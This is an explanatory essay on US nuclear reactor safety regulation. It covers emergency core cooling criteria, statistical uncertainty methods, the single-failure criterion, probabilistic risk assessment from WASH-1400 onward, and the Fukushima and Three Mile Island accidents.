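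Later evidence has weakened the case for the oxidation limit more than for the others. In the 2000s, experiments at Argonne National Laboratory showed that cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal operation and can then turn brittle after much less than 17 percent oxidation. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, McCree (2016) asked the Commission on behalf of its staff to approve the final version. The Commission sent it back in April 2024 without adopting it, so the 1974 figure is still in force. The NRC (2021) also turned down two outside petitions that challenged the temperature limit, and in July 2025 it turned down another, from Ralph Meyer, to drop the temperature and oxidation limits altogether.

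### Pessimism on purpose

In Appendix K to Part 50, the AEC required analysts to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power and that decay heat was 20 percent above the standard estimate of the time. If the cladding dried out while coolant was escaping, they had to treat it as dry until that phase ended, even if it would physically have become wet again sooner. They had to count emergency water as lost if it entered while steam was still blocking its path. Until the water was rising by at least an inch a second, they had to assume that only steam cooled the part of the core above it.

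As with the pessimistic assumptions at Oyster Creek, the case holds only if the deliberate errors outweigh the accidental ones, and nobody could measure that balance in 1974. The assumptions also had side effects on the plants. Because the large break allows so little time, diesel generators had to reach full speed from cold in about ten seconds, and plants regularly tested them that way. These fast starts wore out the engines, so a requirement derived from a very unlikely accident was making the diesels less dependable in a power failure, which is much more common. In 1984 the NRC encouraged plants to do fewer fast starts.

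### What the larger tests showed

LOFT was a working 50-megawatt reactor with about one-sixtieth the volume of a large plant. It did not run its first large-break test with a nuclear core until December 1978, when dozens of commercial reactors were already operating under the rule. The emergency water reached the core, and the cladding temperature peaked at about 960 °F. In a test at higher power in May 1979, the peak was about 1,185 °F. Both peaks were far below the limit, partly because water passing through the core in the first seconds rewetted the cladding. Appendix K does not allow analysts to assume this rewetting. In 1982 the operators made the coolant pumps slow down much faster to prevent this early cooling. The peak rose to about 1,480 °F, and the emergency water still cooled the core.

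LOFT was far from full size, and its fuel was less than half the normal length. Some specialists also suspected that the temperature sensors on the outside of the cladding had helped to cool it. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers in Germany built and tested a full-size reactor vessel, with injected steam in place of a nuclear core. They found that steam rises on the side of the gap nearest the break while much of the water falls on the other side. A vessel as narrow as Semiscale's has no room for the steam and water to separate in this way.

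The AEC was therefore right that the Idaho result would not apply to a power station, but Rosen, Colmar and Rittenhouse correctly argued that the evidence to prove this did not exist when the AEC was licensing the plants.

### Why 59 runs are enough

In 1988, with these results available, the NRC let applicants use a realistic model instead of Appendix K if they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits. The rule gives no figure for that probability, but NRC guidance in 1989 accepted 95 percent.

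A realistic program has dozens of uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat, the size of the break and the value of *h* under different conditions. Analysts give each input a range and a probability distribution, draw a value for every input at random, and run the program. They do this 59 times and compare the highest temperature with the limit.

The number 59 comes from a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Imagine running the program for every possible combination of inputs, and let *T*₉₅ be the temperature that 95 percent of those runs stay below. Nobody knows *T*₉₅, but the chance that any single random run falls below it is 0.95. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fall below it is 0.95ⁿ:

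0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051  and  0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

With 59 runs, there is less than a 5 percent chance that every run missed the hottest 5 percent of possible outcomes. The analysts can therefore be 95 percent confident that their hottest run is at least as hot as *T*₉₅. If that run is below 2,200 °F, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible outcomes are also below 2,200 °F. Engineers call this a 95/95 bound. An applicant who wants a joint bound for temperature, oxidation and hydrogen needs 124 runs.

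The method works for any shape of distribution and any number of inputs, but the applicant must accept the first set of runs. Suppose exactly 95 percent of outcomes are within the limit, so the plant only just qualifies. One set of 59 runs has about a 5 percent chance of falling entirely below the limit, but if the analysts try ten fresh sets, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one will. They could then present that set as proof of a larger margin than the plant has.

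The 95 percent also refers to runs of the program, not to real pipe breaks. If the program leaves out something important, or the ranges for the inputs are too narrow, all 59 runs will share the mistake. The Semiscale tests had exposed an error of this kind. The realistic models have a much better experimental basis than the programs of 1971, but they also give lower temperatures. Several companies have used the difference to run their reactors at higher power, which uses up some of the margin that once covered unknown errors.

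### One failure at a time

However the applicant models the water, the single-failure criterion also requires it to assume that a component of the emergency system will fail. Appendix A to Part 50 defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety functions. To meet the criterion, a system must still do its job after the failure of any one active component, such as a pump that has to start, with the passive components working, and after the failure of any one passive component, such as a pipe, with the active components working. A footnote from the 1970s still describes the conditions for considering passive failures in fluid systems as "under development".

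The applicant must assume the single failure in addition to the pipe break, which is the accident the system has to deal with. The applicant must also assume that the plant has lost its outside electricity supply. If the plant then needs one pump, it must have at least two, each with its own diesel generator, power cables and cooling.

Two pumps are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each fails once in every 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands:

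0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that 5 percent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as the same wrong lubricant or the same faulty repair. The shared cause strikes in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of demands. The other failures remain independent, at 0.0095 for each pump:

0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.00059

The two pumps now fail together about six times in 10,000 demands, nearly always because of the shared cause. Adding a third identical pump, exposed to the same cause, lowers the figure only to about five in 10,000. If the failures were fully independent, all three pumps would fail together only once in a million demands. Any pump after the second usually helps more if it is a different type or in another building.

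The legal definition covers part of this problem by adding that "Multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure". A broken switchboard that stops two pumps is therefore one failure, and the system must survive it. But this rule only helps if somebody thinks of the occurrence beforehand. In March 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, some of them serving supposedly separate systems, and disabled all the emergency core cooling for one reactor. The operators kept its fuel covered with pumps that the designers had not intended for that job.

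### Fukushima Daiichi

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is the hardest case for the method, because the safety systems worked as designed until the event exceeded the design basis. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down, and the emergency diesels started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high went over the sea wall. The owner, TEPCO, had designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and later raised the figure to about 6 metres. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above the sea.

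The water flooded the basements that held most of the diesels, switchboards and batteries. Twelve of the site's 13 diesels stopped supplying power. Some were undamaged, but the switchboards they fed were under water. Adding more diesels in the same basements would not have helped. Without lasting cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three of the buildings.

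A defender of the method can argue that Fukushima Daiichi would have survived if its design basis had included a large enough tsunami. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but its builders had put it on ground almost 15 metres high, and it shut down safely. TEPCO's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a large earthquake off the coast could send nearly 16 metres of water onto the Fukushima site, but the company commissioned further study and built no new defences before the disaster.

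The design basis method made it easier to leave the underestimate of tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi uncorrected. Once TEPCO and the regulator had agreed on 6 metres, nobody had to demonstrate what would happen at 11. The plant suddenly lost almost all its protection when the sea reached the buildings, which engineers call a cliff edge. Under Japanese guidance, designers also did not have to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because it was expected to be restored soon. In the United States, attention to the largest pipe break had likewise drawn effort away from small breaks and operator error, as the Three Mile Island accident showed.

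There are still good reasons to keep the method. A fixed accident with numerical limits has the usual advantages of a detailed rule, which Kendall and Ford used well. It does not depend on estimates of how often rare events happen, which were very poor in the 1970s. Equipment sized for the largest break is also useful in many accidents that nobody analysed. The sensible remedy is to add to the list, and regulators have mostly done so. Since 1988, US plants have had to plan for a loss of all alternating-current power, and in 2012 the NRC ordered them to keep portable pumps and generators for events beyond the design basis.

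### What the 2026 proposals would change

The July 2026 proposal would leave 10 CFR 50.46 in place and add a voluntary alternative, 50.46a. The NRC says the alternative would cover newer types of fuel and use the embrittlement research that the Commission declined to adopt in 2024. A company could stay with the 17 percent limit.

The proposal would change the single-failure criterion less directly. The general design criteria in Appendix A require emergency cooling to survive a single failure, and a company that wants to depart from these criteria may currently need a formal exemption. Under the proposal, it could instead justify the departure in its application. The NRC expects to review the justification as it does now, so the burden would stay with the applicant. A separate provision would let companies propose their own acceptance criteria in place of existing numerical limits, as long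 as they keep adequate safety margins and several layers of defence.

A larger change concerns how accidents get onto the list. The draft guidance would sort them by the estimated frequency of the event that starts them, as Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) explains:

| Frequency per reactor per year | Treatment |
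|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Design basis event, with traditional pessimistic analysis |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond the design basis, with realistic analysis, a check for cliff edges and credit for ordinary equipment |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No analysis, unless another rule requires it |

To allow for uncertainty, the applicant would compare the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the frequency with these thresholds. Experts estimate that the frequency of a complete break of the largest pipe is below one in a million, so this accident, which shaped today's plants, would drop off the list if 50.46 did not explicitly require applicants to consider it.

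The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the approach viable but questioned the draft's assumption that any design that complies with Part 50 has enough layers of defence. The committee argued that this assumption holds for the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote the rules, but not obviously for new designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating experience.

Frequency thresholds alone would also not have solved the problem at Fukushima. Sand layers inland show that a comparable tsunami struck the same coast in 869. Two such waves in about 1,150 years suggest a frequency of around one in 1,000 a year, which would put them well inside the proposed design basis. Before 2011, analysts would have had only the 869 tsunami to count, and they would have had to decide how much weight to give the sand as evidence.

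## Accident probabilities: the Reactor Safety Study

Estimating how often a large tsunami will strike is one part of a probabilistic risk assessment, which follows chains of component failures and human errors to calculate how often accidents of different severity will happen. The first full assessment for nuclear power plants was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report after its director, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The AEC started the study in 1972, and it took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

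The AEC already had a 1957 estimate from Brookhaven National Laboratory that a large accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and arrived at about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to an NRC historical account, some AEC officials hoped the new study would prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

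### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a fault and splits in two at each safety function, which either works or fails. In an example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in every 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Emergency cooling then fails 0.5 percent of the time, and when it does, the core melts. The containment fails 0.1 percent of the time if the core is intact, but 10 percent of the time if it melts, because of the steam and hydrogen.

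| Emergency cooling | Containment | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Holds | 0.001 × 0.995 × 0.999 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Works | Fails | 0.001 × 0.995 × 0.001 | about 1 in 1 million |
| Fails | Holds | 0.001 × 0.005 × 0.9 | about 1 in 220,000 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.001 × 0.005 × 0.1 | 1 in 2 million |

The core melts in the last two rows, which add up to a core damage frequency from pipe breaks of one in 200,000 reactor-years. A full assessment adds the totals from many such trees. The tree uses two different probabilities of containment failure because that probability depends on what has already gone wrong. An analyst who used 0.1 percent throughout would put the worst outcome at one in 200 million reactor-years, a hundred times too low.

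The 0.5 percent for emergency cooling has to come from somewhere, and plants need the system too rarely for anyone to count its failures. A fault tree works backwards from the failure to causes that people can count. In this example, no emergency water reaches the core if any one of three things happens:

- both pumps fail, at 0.03 each: 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009
- a valve that both pumps share stays shut: 0.001
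- workers leave the system switched off after a test: 0.003

The pumps' failure probabilities are multiplied because both pumps have to fail (an "and" gate). This assumes that they fail independently, so any common-cause failure needs its own entry in the tree. The probabilities of the three causes can be added, to a close approximation, because any one of them is enough (an "or" gate). The total is 0.0049, or about 0.5 percent, and perfect pumps would reduce it by less than a fifth. In real systems, too, Rasmussen's team often found that human error and maintenance contributed more than broken hardware.

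The team drew its trees for two real plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Most of the failure rates came from other industries, such as coal-fired power stations and chemical works, because reactors had too little operating history. Many were uncertain by a factor of 3 or 10 in either direction. The team used a computer to recalculate the trees many times with random values from these ranges to see how uncertain the result was.

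### One in 20,000

The NRC study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year somewhere in the country. The most likely melt would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The study's figures for worse accidents were much lower:

| Deaths soon after the accident | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
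|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The Reactor Safety Study estimated in its executive summary that a reactor accident was as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people in the United States. It estimated that a hurricane would kill that many once every 25 years, and an air crash once every 2,000 years. It put an individual's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 2 million for lightning.

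These comparisons counted only deaths within about a year, although the main danger to the public from most large releases is cancer decades later. The summary estimated separately that an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or roughly 5,000 over 30 years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the chance of the deadly meteorite. The study explained that it had no comparable figures for the delayed effects of other disasters. That is a fair reason for leaving cancers out of the chart, but people remembered the meteorite comparison rather than the separate cancer figures.

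### The Lewis Committee

After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall and others, the NRC appointed seven scientists in 1977 to review the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the study's method but criticised much of the way it was applied.

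Lewis and colleagues thought event trees and fault trees were sound because they simply implement logic, and wanted the NRC to use them more. The Reactor Safety Study had already used them to find that the largest contributor to core melts at the pressurised water plant was a problem with check valves, which the owners of the affected reactors then dealt with. It had also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error mattered a great deal. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not yet reflect this finding. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved all three.

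Their main criticism was that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. One of their examples was the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of

0.0001³ = 10⁻¹²

The study took this as its lower bound. For an upper bound, it assumed that in 1 percent of cases where one rod fails, the others fail too:

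0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶

The study then took the square root of the product of the two bounds, which is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have been 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher, and no evidence favoured one kind of average over the other. The lower bound was also absurd, since rods share parts and maintenance crews. The committee wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". It preferred an NRC staff estimate for the whole shutdown system, which was four or five times higher than the study's and was based on one system that had turned out not to work during a test in Germany.

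The study also treated some events with ordinary causes as random. During the Browns Ferry fire, the last four working pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they ran on compressed air and the tank had run out. The study assumed that they could have failed at random at any moment, and calculated a 63 percent chance of their failing sooner, when it would have been more dangerous. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

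Reviewers could not tell whether the study's estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. It could have been too high because the study used pessimistic assumptions taken from licensing and gave operators little credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry. It could have been too low because the study handled common-cause failure badly and unconvincingly dismissed fires and earthquakes as minor risks. The study also applied the results from two plants to about 100, although many boiling water reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that, at Peach Bottom, had cut the calculated frequency of one kind of melt by a factor of ten.

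Understating the uncertainty also lowers the estimated average, which determines how many accidents to expect across a whole fleet. The study generally reported medians and assumed log-normal distributions, whose skew makes the average higher than the median. If the median is one in 20,000 and the 95th percentile is 5 times higher, as the study's stated uncertainty suggests, the average is about one in 12,000. If the 95th percentile is 20 times higher, the average is about one in 3,800.

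Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the main result. The company, which had worked on the original study, thought the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than 4 times too low. But it agreed that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen accepted this criticism too.

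The committee criticized the executive summary most harshly, and most of the study's readers read no further than that. It included too little about the uncertainties or the full consequences of an accident, and people had used it to argue that reactors were acceptably safe. The full report was so hard to follow that outside experts could not check it properly. If an applicant has to demonstrate safety with such a calculation, a reviewer must be able to trace each number to its source.

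### Withdrawal, then wider use

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. In the statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie 1979), the Commission added that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported more use of risk assessment in regulation, although many newspapers took the statement as a rejection of the whole study. The staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. This distinction makes sense because an error that affects two designs equally has little effect on a comparison between them but directly affects an estimate of absolute risk.

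The NRC nevertheless returned to absolute figures because it wanted to define how safe was safe enough. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the idea to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members proposed trial goals in 1980. These included no more than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years and a separate limit on how often a melt should lead to a large release. The members doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower melt frequency with high confidence, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, so they did not ask for one.

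The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. Americans had roughly a one in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit is about one in 2 million a year. A second goal applies the same 0.1 percent to cancer deaths within ten miles. In practice, the NRC mostly uses simpler substitutes, above all a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC uses the goals to guide its rulemaking, but they do not define adequate protection, and a plant does not get a licence just by meeting them.

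In a policy statement of August 1995, the Commission said that it would use probabilistic methods more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. They were to complement the traditional analysis and its layers of defence. NRC guidance from 1998 turned this into numbers for companies that want to change something at a licensed plant:

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Usual treatment |
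|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | The NRC will normally consider the change |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will consider it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC will not normally accept it |

For example, a company might ask to test a pump every three months instead of every month. If it calculates that this would raise core damage frequency from 30 to 30.5 per million reactor-years, the increase of 0.5 per million falls in the first row. The company must still show that enough safety margin and layers of defence remain.

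Applicants for a combined licence under Part 52 have to describe a probabilistic risk assessment of their plant and the assessment's results. The NRC also uses risk estimates to grade the violations its inspectors find, from green to red. The NRC says it combines these estimates with engineering judgement. The July 2026 proposal to sort accidents by frequency would give them more weight.

### Predicted and actual accidents

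The world's power reactors have now run for about 21,000 reactor-years. Five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The rate depends on how one counts them:

- by reactor: 5 ÷ 21,000, or about 1 in 4,200
- by accident: 3 ÷ 21,000, or 1 in 7,000

Adding smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, would raise the rate further. The 1975 study predicted one in 20,000, and current estimates for US plants are mostly between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The observed rate therefore looks about three to five times higher than the study predicted, and higher than nearly all the current estimates.

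The gap is less conclusive than it looks. At one in 20,000, the expected number of accidents in 21,000 reactor-years is 1.05. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−1.05) × (1 + 1.05 + 1.05²/2) ≈ 0.09

A 9 percent chance of three accidents is not remote. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately would raise the total to five accidents and lower the chance to about 0.5 percent, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they were not independent. If the probability were one in 100,000, the chance of three accidents would be about 0.1 percent. The record is hard to reconcile with the most optimistic estimates, if they are meant to describe the whole world fleet.

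Defenders of present plants object that the historical accident record is a poor guide to their risk. Chernobyl was a Soviet design whose power could surge when its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment. Fukushima Daiichi stood too low on a coast with a history of large tsunamis. Operators everywhere also changed their plants and training after each accident, so an average over 70 years includes many hazards that no longer exist. The United States has had one severe core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and none since 1979.

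Critics reply that it is easy to find a reason for excluding an accident once it has happened. Before 2011, most people would have counted Japan's American-designed reactors among well-run plants. The record also includes the effects of bad management, weak regulators and design errors, which the calculations tend to miss. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for example, says that risk studies of US plants assume the plants comply with safety requirements, have no design faults and do not deteriorate with age, although more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems are reported every year.

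The defenders are right that the world average is a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant today. But the people making the estimates have been surprised more often than their estimates implied, as the critics point out. The accident-free US record since 1979 is also too short to settle the question. With no accidents in *n* reactor-years, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the frequency is about 3/*n* per reactor-year. For roughly 4,700 reactor-years, that is one in 1,600. Showing a frequency below one in 20,000 from experience alone would take 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 640 years with today's 94 US reactors.

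Near misses provide more data. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1982 report for the NRC screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 events that were significant steps towards core damage. Three Mile Island ranked as the most serious, followed by the Browns Ferry fire. This method can reveal a chain of failures that nobody had included in a fault tree or event tree, but analysts still have to estimate how close each event came to disaster.

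### Accidents missing from the tree

The final version of the Reactor Safety Study came out seven months after the Browns Ferry fire. The team added an analysis of the fire in an appendix and put the chance that it would have led to a core melt at one in 300. The study still did not list fire among the important causes of accidents.

By 1978 the largest US reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, with one fire of this kind. As a rough calculation, if such fires happen once in 300 reactor-years and one in 300 leads to a melt, they add about one melt in 90,000 reactor-years, which raises the study's total by about a fifth. If one in 30 leads to a melt, they add one in 9,000 reactor-years, and the total more than triples. Better data on pumps and valves would not have revealed either error. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants estimated that fires at Peach Bottom would cause core damage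 about four times as often as all faults inside the plant's own systems.

The Reactor Safety Study stated in 1975 that it could not prove it had included every important accident, but described a serious omission as unlikely because its search had been systematic. Lewis and colleagues agreed that no tree can be complete in the mathematical sense, and thought the aim should be to show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted". Some of them took comfort from the fact that nobody since 1975 had found a new accident sequence that would double the estimated risk. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone applying the method to something as complex as a reactor could be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show.

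The NRC's 1990 study listed several types of failure that analysts had overlooked or underestimated in 1975, including leaks through the seals of the main coolant pumps. It also found new ways for operators to recover. It advised readers to view core damage frequencies below one in 100,000 with caution, partly because the analysis might have missed some events.

If every number in the trees is right, the sum of the known sequences is a minimum for the true frequency, since any forgotten accident can only add to it. An estimate can therefore show that a plant is too dangerous, or which of its known weaknesses to fix first. But an applicant has to show that the risk is low enough, which requires a maximum. Pessimistic numbers can leave room for some omissions, but nobody can calculate how much is enough. This is the best argument for requiring a containment and several layers of defence whatever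 the estimated risk, since they may also work against an accident nobody has imagined.

The July 2026 proposal has the same problem. Its upper 95 percent confidence bounds allow for poor data about events on the list, but an event missing from the list has no estimated frequency.

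## Compliance and safety: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about half the fuel melted in the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Some pumps had stopped, a valve had failed to close, and the operators had misunderstood what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had found ordinary faults of this kind to be important. Unit 2 had been in commercial service for only three months, so the NRC had recently accepted its owner's demonstration that it was safe enough.

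### A leak at the top of the circuit

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that send water to the steam generators stopped. Without that water, the generators could not carry enough heat out of the reactor's cooling circuit, so the pressure in the circuit rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had signalled the valve to close.

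The operators could have recognised the leak in other ways, but the water level misled them. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no instrument for the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel is always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the circuit, with steam above the water. If a pipe lower down leaks, the level and the pressure fall together. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As steam escaped, the pressure fell until water elsewhere in the circuit boiled. The new steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

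Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. A few minutes later the operators saw the pressurizer filling up, so they stopped one pump and cut back the flow from another. Their instructors had taught them never to let it fill completely, because without its steam cushion a small change in temperature can cause a damaging surge in pressure. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were moving a mixture of water and steam, so the operators turned those off too. The top of the core dried out. A supervisor who had just arrived closed a backup valve behind the stuck one at 6:22 a.m., but by then the fuel was badly damaged. All of it was eventually damaged, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by NEI, the industry's trade association.

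The containment held, and very little radioactive material got out. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received about 1 millirem on average, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. Nobody at the site boundary could have received as much as 100 millirem, which is about what people there get from natural sources in a year. The total dose was therefore about 2,000 person-rem. At the usual assumed rate of about five fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, that would cause about one extra death, which no study could detect among the some 400,000 people who would die of cancer anyway.

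The licensing analysis had covered much of this sequence, but not the steps that did the damage:

| Step | Treatment in the licensing analysis |
|---|---|
| Feedwater pumps stop | Covered, as a disturbance to be expected |
| Relief valve opens and the reactor shuts down | Covered |
| Relief valve sticks open | Small leaks covered in general, but not the effect of one at the top of the pressurizer |
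| Operators cut back emergency cooling | Not covered, since the analysis assumed the pumps would keep running |
| Cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen | Limited to 1 percent of the cladding, but about 45 percent reacted |
| Hydrogen burns inside the containment | Not covered on this scale, but the building was strong enough |

The single-failure criterion covered the loss of one emergency pump, but not operators switching off working pumps. The containment did survive the hydrogen burn, because its designers had made it strong enough for a large pipe break. The burn raised the pressure to about 28 pounds per square inch, well below the building's design pressure of 60.

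### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, almost the same accident had begun at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there because its control circuit lacked a relay, according to NRC records. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the crew cut back emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, worked out what was wrong, and the crew closed the backup valve. They also had more time than the Three Mile Island operators, because the reactor had been running at only about 9 percent of full power, so its fuel gave off much less decay heat.

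In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan recalls that five licensed operators at Davis-Besse made or went along with the decision to stop the pumps. B&W failed trainees in its certification exam if they broke the rule against filling the pressurizer. The rule was correct for leaks lower in the circuit, the only kind the training covered. Derivan argues that neither B&W nor its competitor Westinghouse had correctly analysed a leak from the steam at the top of the pressurizer, so the operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island followed the rule in a situation that the people who wrote it had not understood.

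B&W had several chances to find this out. On 1 November 1977 one of its engineers, Kelly, suggested guidelines on when operators should leave the emergency pumps running. His colleague Walters replied nine days later that the crew had responded correctly given their training. Walters assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, the same mistake that had misled the crew. A more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, asked for new instructions in February 1978, but his request was delayed by another department's questions, and the operators at Three Mile Island never heard of it.

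The NRC also knew about the event. Derivan says that its regional office disliked the plant's report because it did not describe stopping the pumps as an operator error. That objection misdirected the NRC. Other plants had little to learn from one crew's mistake, but if the crew had done what every B&W customer's operators were taught to do, all of those plants had the same problem.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

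President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, *The Need for Change*, came out in October 1979. The commission thought the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if the operators had not made errors. But it blamed those errors largely on poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse.

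The commission's broader criticism was of how the industry and the NRC thought about safety. The rules were so numerous and complex that companies and regulators put immense effort into satisfying them, and compliance was "equated with safety". The commission also found that people had concentrated on large pipe breaks and assumed that a plant that could survive one could survive anything smaller. Automatic equipment deals with a large break, but small failures develop slowly and in confusing combinations, so their outcome depends much more on the operators. The NRC's reviewers had largely ignored the operators.

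Derivan thinks the commission let the operators take the blame. He suspects the commission realised that B&W had misunderstood its own reactor but avoided saying so, partly because a lawsuit between the plant's owner and B&W was coming. He offers no direct evidence for that motive, and the commission did criticise B&W's training and its handling of the 1977 event. But he is right about the operators' central decision, because about a dozen operators at two plants made the same choice for the same reason, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

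The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, and an outside committee to oversee the agency. It recommended that the NRC systematically study operating experience, and check a company's competence and the state's emergency plan before granting any new licence. It told the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence, and to train operators at accredited institutions. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

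### How a list can narrow the search

Satisfying a list of requirements might make people worse at finding dangers that are not on it, for several reasons. The work takes up the time of engineers who would otherwise look for them. A company also has little reason to look, since a newly discovered hazard may delay its licence or force it to rebuild something, and it gets no credit for finding a hazard that nobody knew about. And once the regulator has approved the plant, the company and the regulator can each believe that the other has considered what the list leaves out.

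A list also determines which parts of the plant get attention. The relief valve at Three Mile Island did not count as a safety-related component because it had a backup valve behind it. The Kemeny Commission found that the backup valve did not count either, because the relief valve was in front of it. Each classification made some sense by itself, but together they left a possible leak in the cooling circuit outside the strictest quality rules. B&W's relief valves had stuck open at least nine times before the accident.

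Finally, passing a check becomes weaker evidence of general competence once everybody prepares for that check. Suppose half of all applicants are careful and half are careless, and that 95 percent of the careful ones would pass a surprise inspection, but only 30 percent of the careless ones. An applicant that passes is then careful with a probability of

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76

If the careless applicants get the list in advance and 90 percent of them learn to pass, the figure falls to

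0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The numbers are invented. The plants in the second case may well be safer, because the careless applicants have fixed everything on the list. But the regulator now knows almost nothing about how those applicants handle anything that isn't on it.

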